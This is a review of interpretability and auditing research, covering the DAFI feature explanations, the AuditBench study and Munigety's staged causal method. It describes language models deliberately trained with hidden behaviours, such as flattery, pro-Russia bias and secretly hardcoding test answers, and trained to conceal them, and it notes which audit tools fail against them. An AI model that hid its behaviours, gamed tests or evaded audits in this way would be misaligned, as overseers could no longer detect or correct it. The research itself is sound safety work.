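DAFI revises its hypotheses against the scores in the table, but it can also change the evidence behind them. When an output hypothesis scores badly, the agent can replace the passages used for steering and adjust the steering strength. Some of the increase may therefore come from finding conditions that produce a tidier list of tokens. The saved notes could have the same effect, because the agent can learn from them what tends to pass. A good check would be to freeze the final hypotheses and score them on new passages at strengths the agent had not chosen.

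DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the hypotheses and did most of the judging. A second model agreed with 80.4% of its pass-or-fail decisions on the functional hypotheses. Two of the researchers rated 40 of these hypotheses without seeing the scores, and their decisions matched the judge's 95.0% and 92.5% of the time. However, the judge and the researchers rated whether the connection was plausible and fitted the evidence, and did not test whether the model being studied uses the feature that way when it writes normally.

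The pass rate also depends on the thresholds. Raising the input requirement from 80% to 90% lowers DAFI's pass rate from 80% to 49.6%, and requiring a functional score of 5 lowers it to 16.4%. DAFI's final explanations still pass more often than its first attempts at every combination of thresholds the researchers tried. The evidence that revision helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that 80% of the final explanations are correct.

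At 758,000 tokens per feature, a shortlist of 50 would need about 38 million tokens, and the whole dictionary would need 12.4 billion.

### Do more tools help an investigator?

An accurate explanation of a feature helps in an audit only if the investigator can use it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that they had trained to have hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and secretly hardcoding the answers to impossible programming tasks.

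Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers instilled it in two of them with example conversations and in the other two with fictional documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess. One method used only examples of answers that concealed the behaviour. The other, KTO, also penalised answers that revealed it, and made the models harder to audit.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

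| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's reply begins, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester, with its default scenarios | 30.9% |
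| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They worked only when a second model wrote a large, varied batch of prompts, and were no better than chat alone when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

Five of the tools used internal activations: SAE features, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and vocabulary projection from a middle layer. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models trained on documents without KTO, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points in models trained with KTO. SAE features and vocabulary projection gave little benefit for any type of model.

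SAE features did help in one case, where a model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 runs. With SAE features, it succeeded in eight, because labels about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the tools that use a second model.

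### Why useful evidence went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge model that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether a tool's output gave strong evidence of it. In another, a model made ten guesses about the behaviour from the tool's output alone. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three explanations for it.

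The agent often didn't use a tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it.

Some tools distracted the investigating agents. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they didn't have, so the agents spent time on false leads.

The agent also failed to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. For the model that hardcoded answers, the SAE tool returned a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. It could instead have given the model an impossible task with visible test cases and checked whether the solution merely reproduced the expected answers. A judge that already knows the behaviour will easily recognise the programming feature as a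 clue, so the first test without the agent probably overstates how useful the clue is to someone who doesn't know the behaviour.

These results are good evidence against giving an agent a long list of features and expecting it to work out what matters. They are weaker evidence about the staged procedure, because the SAE tool returned features from 50 fixed prompts and the agent couldn't choose other text, test a label or steer a feature. The benchmark also added one tool at a time, so it doesn't show whether several would work better together. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, and the researchers think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

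Different methods can still find different problems in the same data, so an investigator who uses only one can miss a whole class of findings. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed more than 6,000 records from a training run in which language models played the strategy game Diplomacy. SAE features revealed detailed patterns such as role-playing, broken output and switching between languages. Summaries by a language model revealed strategic behaviour and bugs in the game environment.

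For an audit, it therefore seems best to begin with varied prompts and use features to suggest further ones. Each shortlisted feature should lead to a specific prediction about the model's behaviour that a prompt can test.

### A five-stage alternative

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, proposes a different order:

1. Write down the hypotheses and what would count as evidence for them.
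2. Extract candidate features.
3. Test by intervention whether they affect the output.
4. Repeat the tests on different text.
5. Measure how well the features work in practice, for example as monitors.

This sequence emphasises labels less and requires a causal test. It suits circuit analysis, where the investigator already has a behaviour to explain. Applying it to every feature in a dictionary would take a lot of work, so it fits best after the investigator has made a shortlist.

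Munigety demonstrated the combined approach on GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Munigety first copied parts of the model's internal state between prompts to find where the name affects the output, then trained a small SAE at that point. Each of the 16 names had a feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient and much less active when they were the giver.

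With 15 of these features switched off at once, the model still chose the correct name on 98.4% of prompts. The features did contribute, since switching one off usually lowered the score of its corresponding name, but the model evidently had other ways to reach the answer. Without this test, someone might have concluded from the earlier results that the model relied on these features to choose the name.

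Among ten features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). With so few features, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time. The result is weak evidence of a general rule, but it is a reason not to rank features by selectivity alone.

In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the prompts as "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features stayed strongly active, but the average effect of switching one off fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the name "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A feature can therefore remain a good detector when the wording changes but lose much of its effect on the output. This is a reason to repeat the staged procedure's output test on reworded passages before giving the output claim high confidence.

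In the last stage, Munigety treated the features as monitors for which name the model is about to produce. All ten perfectly separated the positive from the negative prompts, even after rewording. However, the negative prompts didn't contain the name, so a feature that only detected the name would also have had a perfect score. Negative prompts in which the same person is named as the giver would have been a fairer test.

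Munigety also estimated that monitoring could reduce the cost of errors from $1,000 to about $9 per 1,000 queries. The estimate assumes that 2% of the model's answers are wrong, each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm costs $0.42. Anyone planning to use such a monitor would need to measure these figures for their own system, along with how often the monitor fails on realistic near misses.
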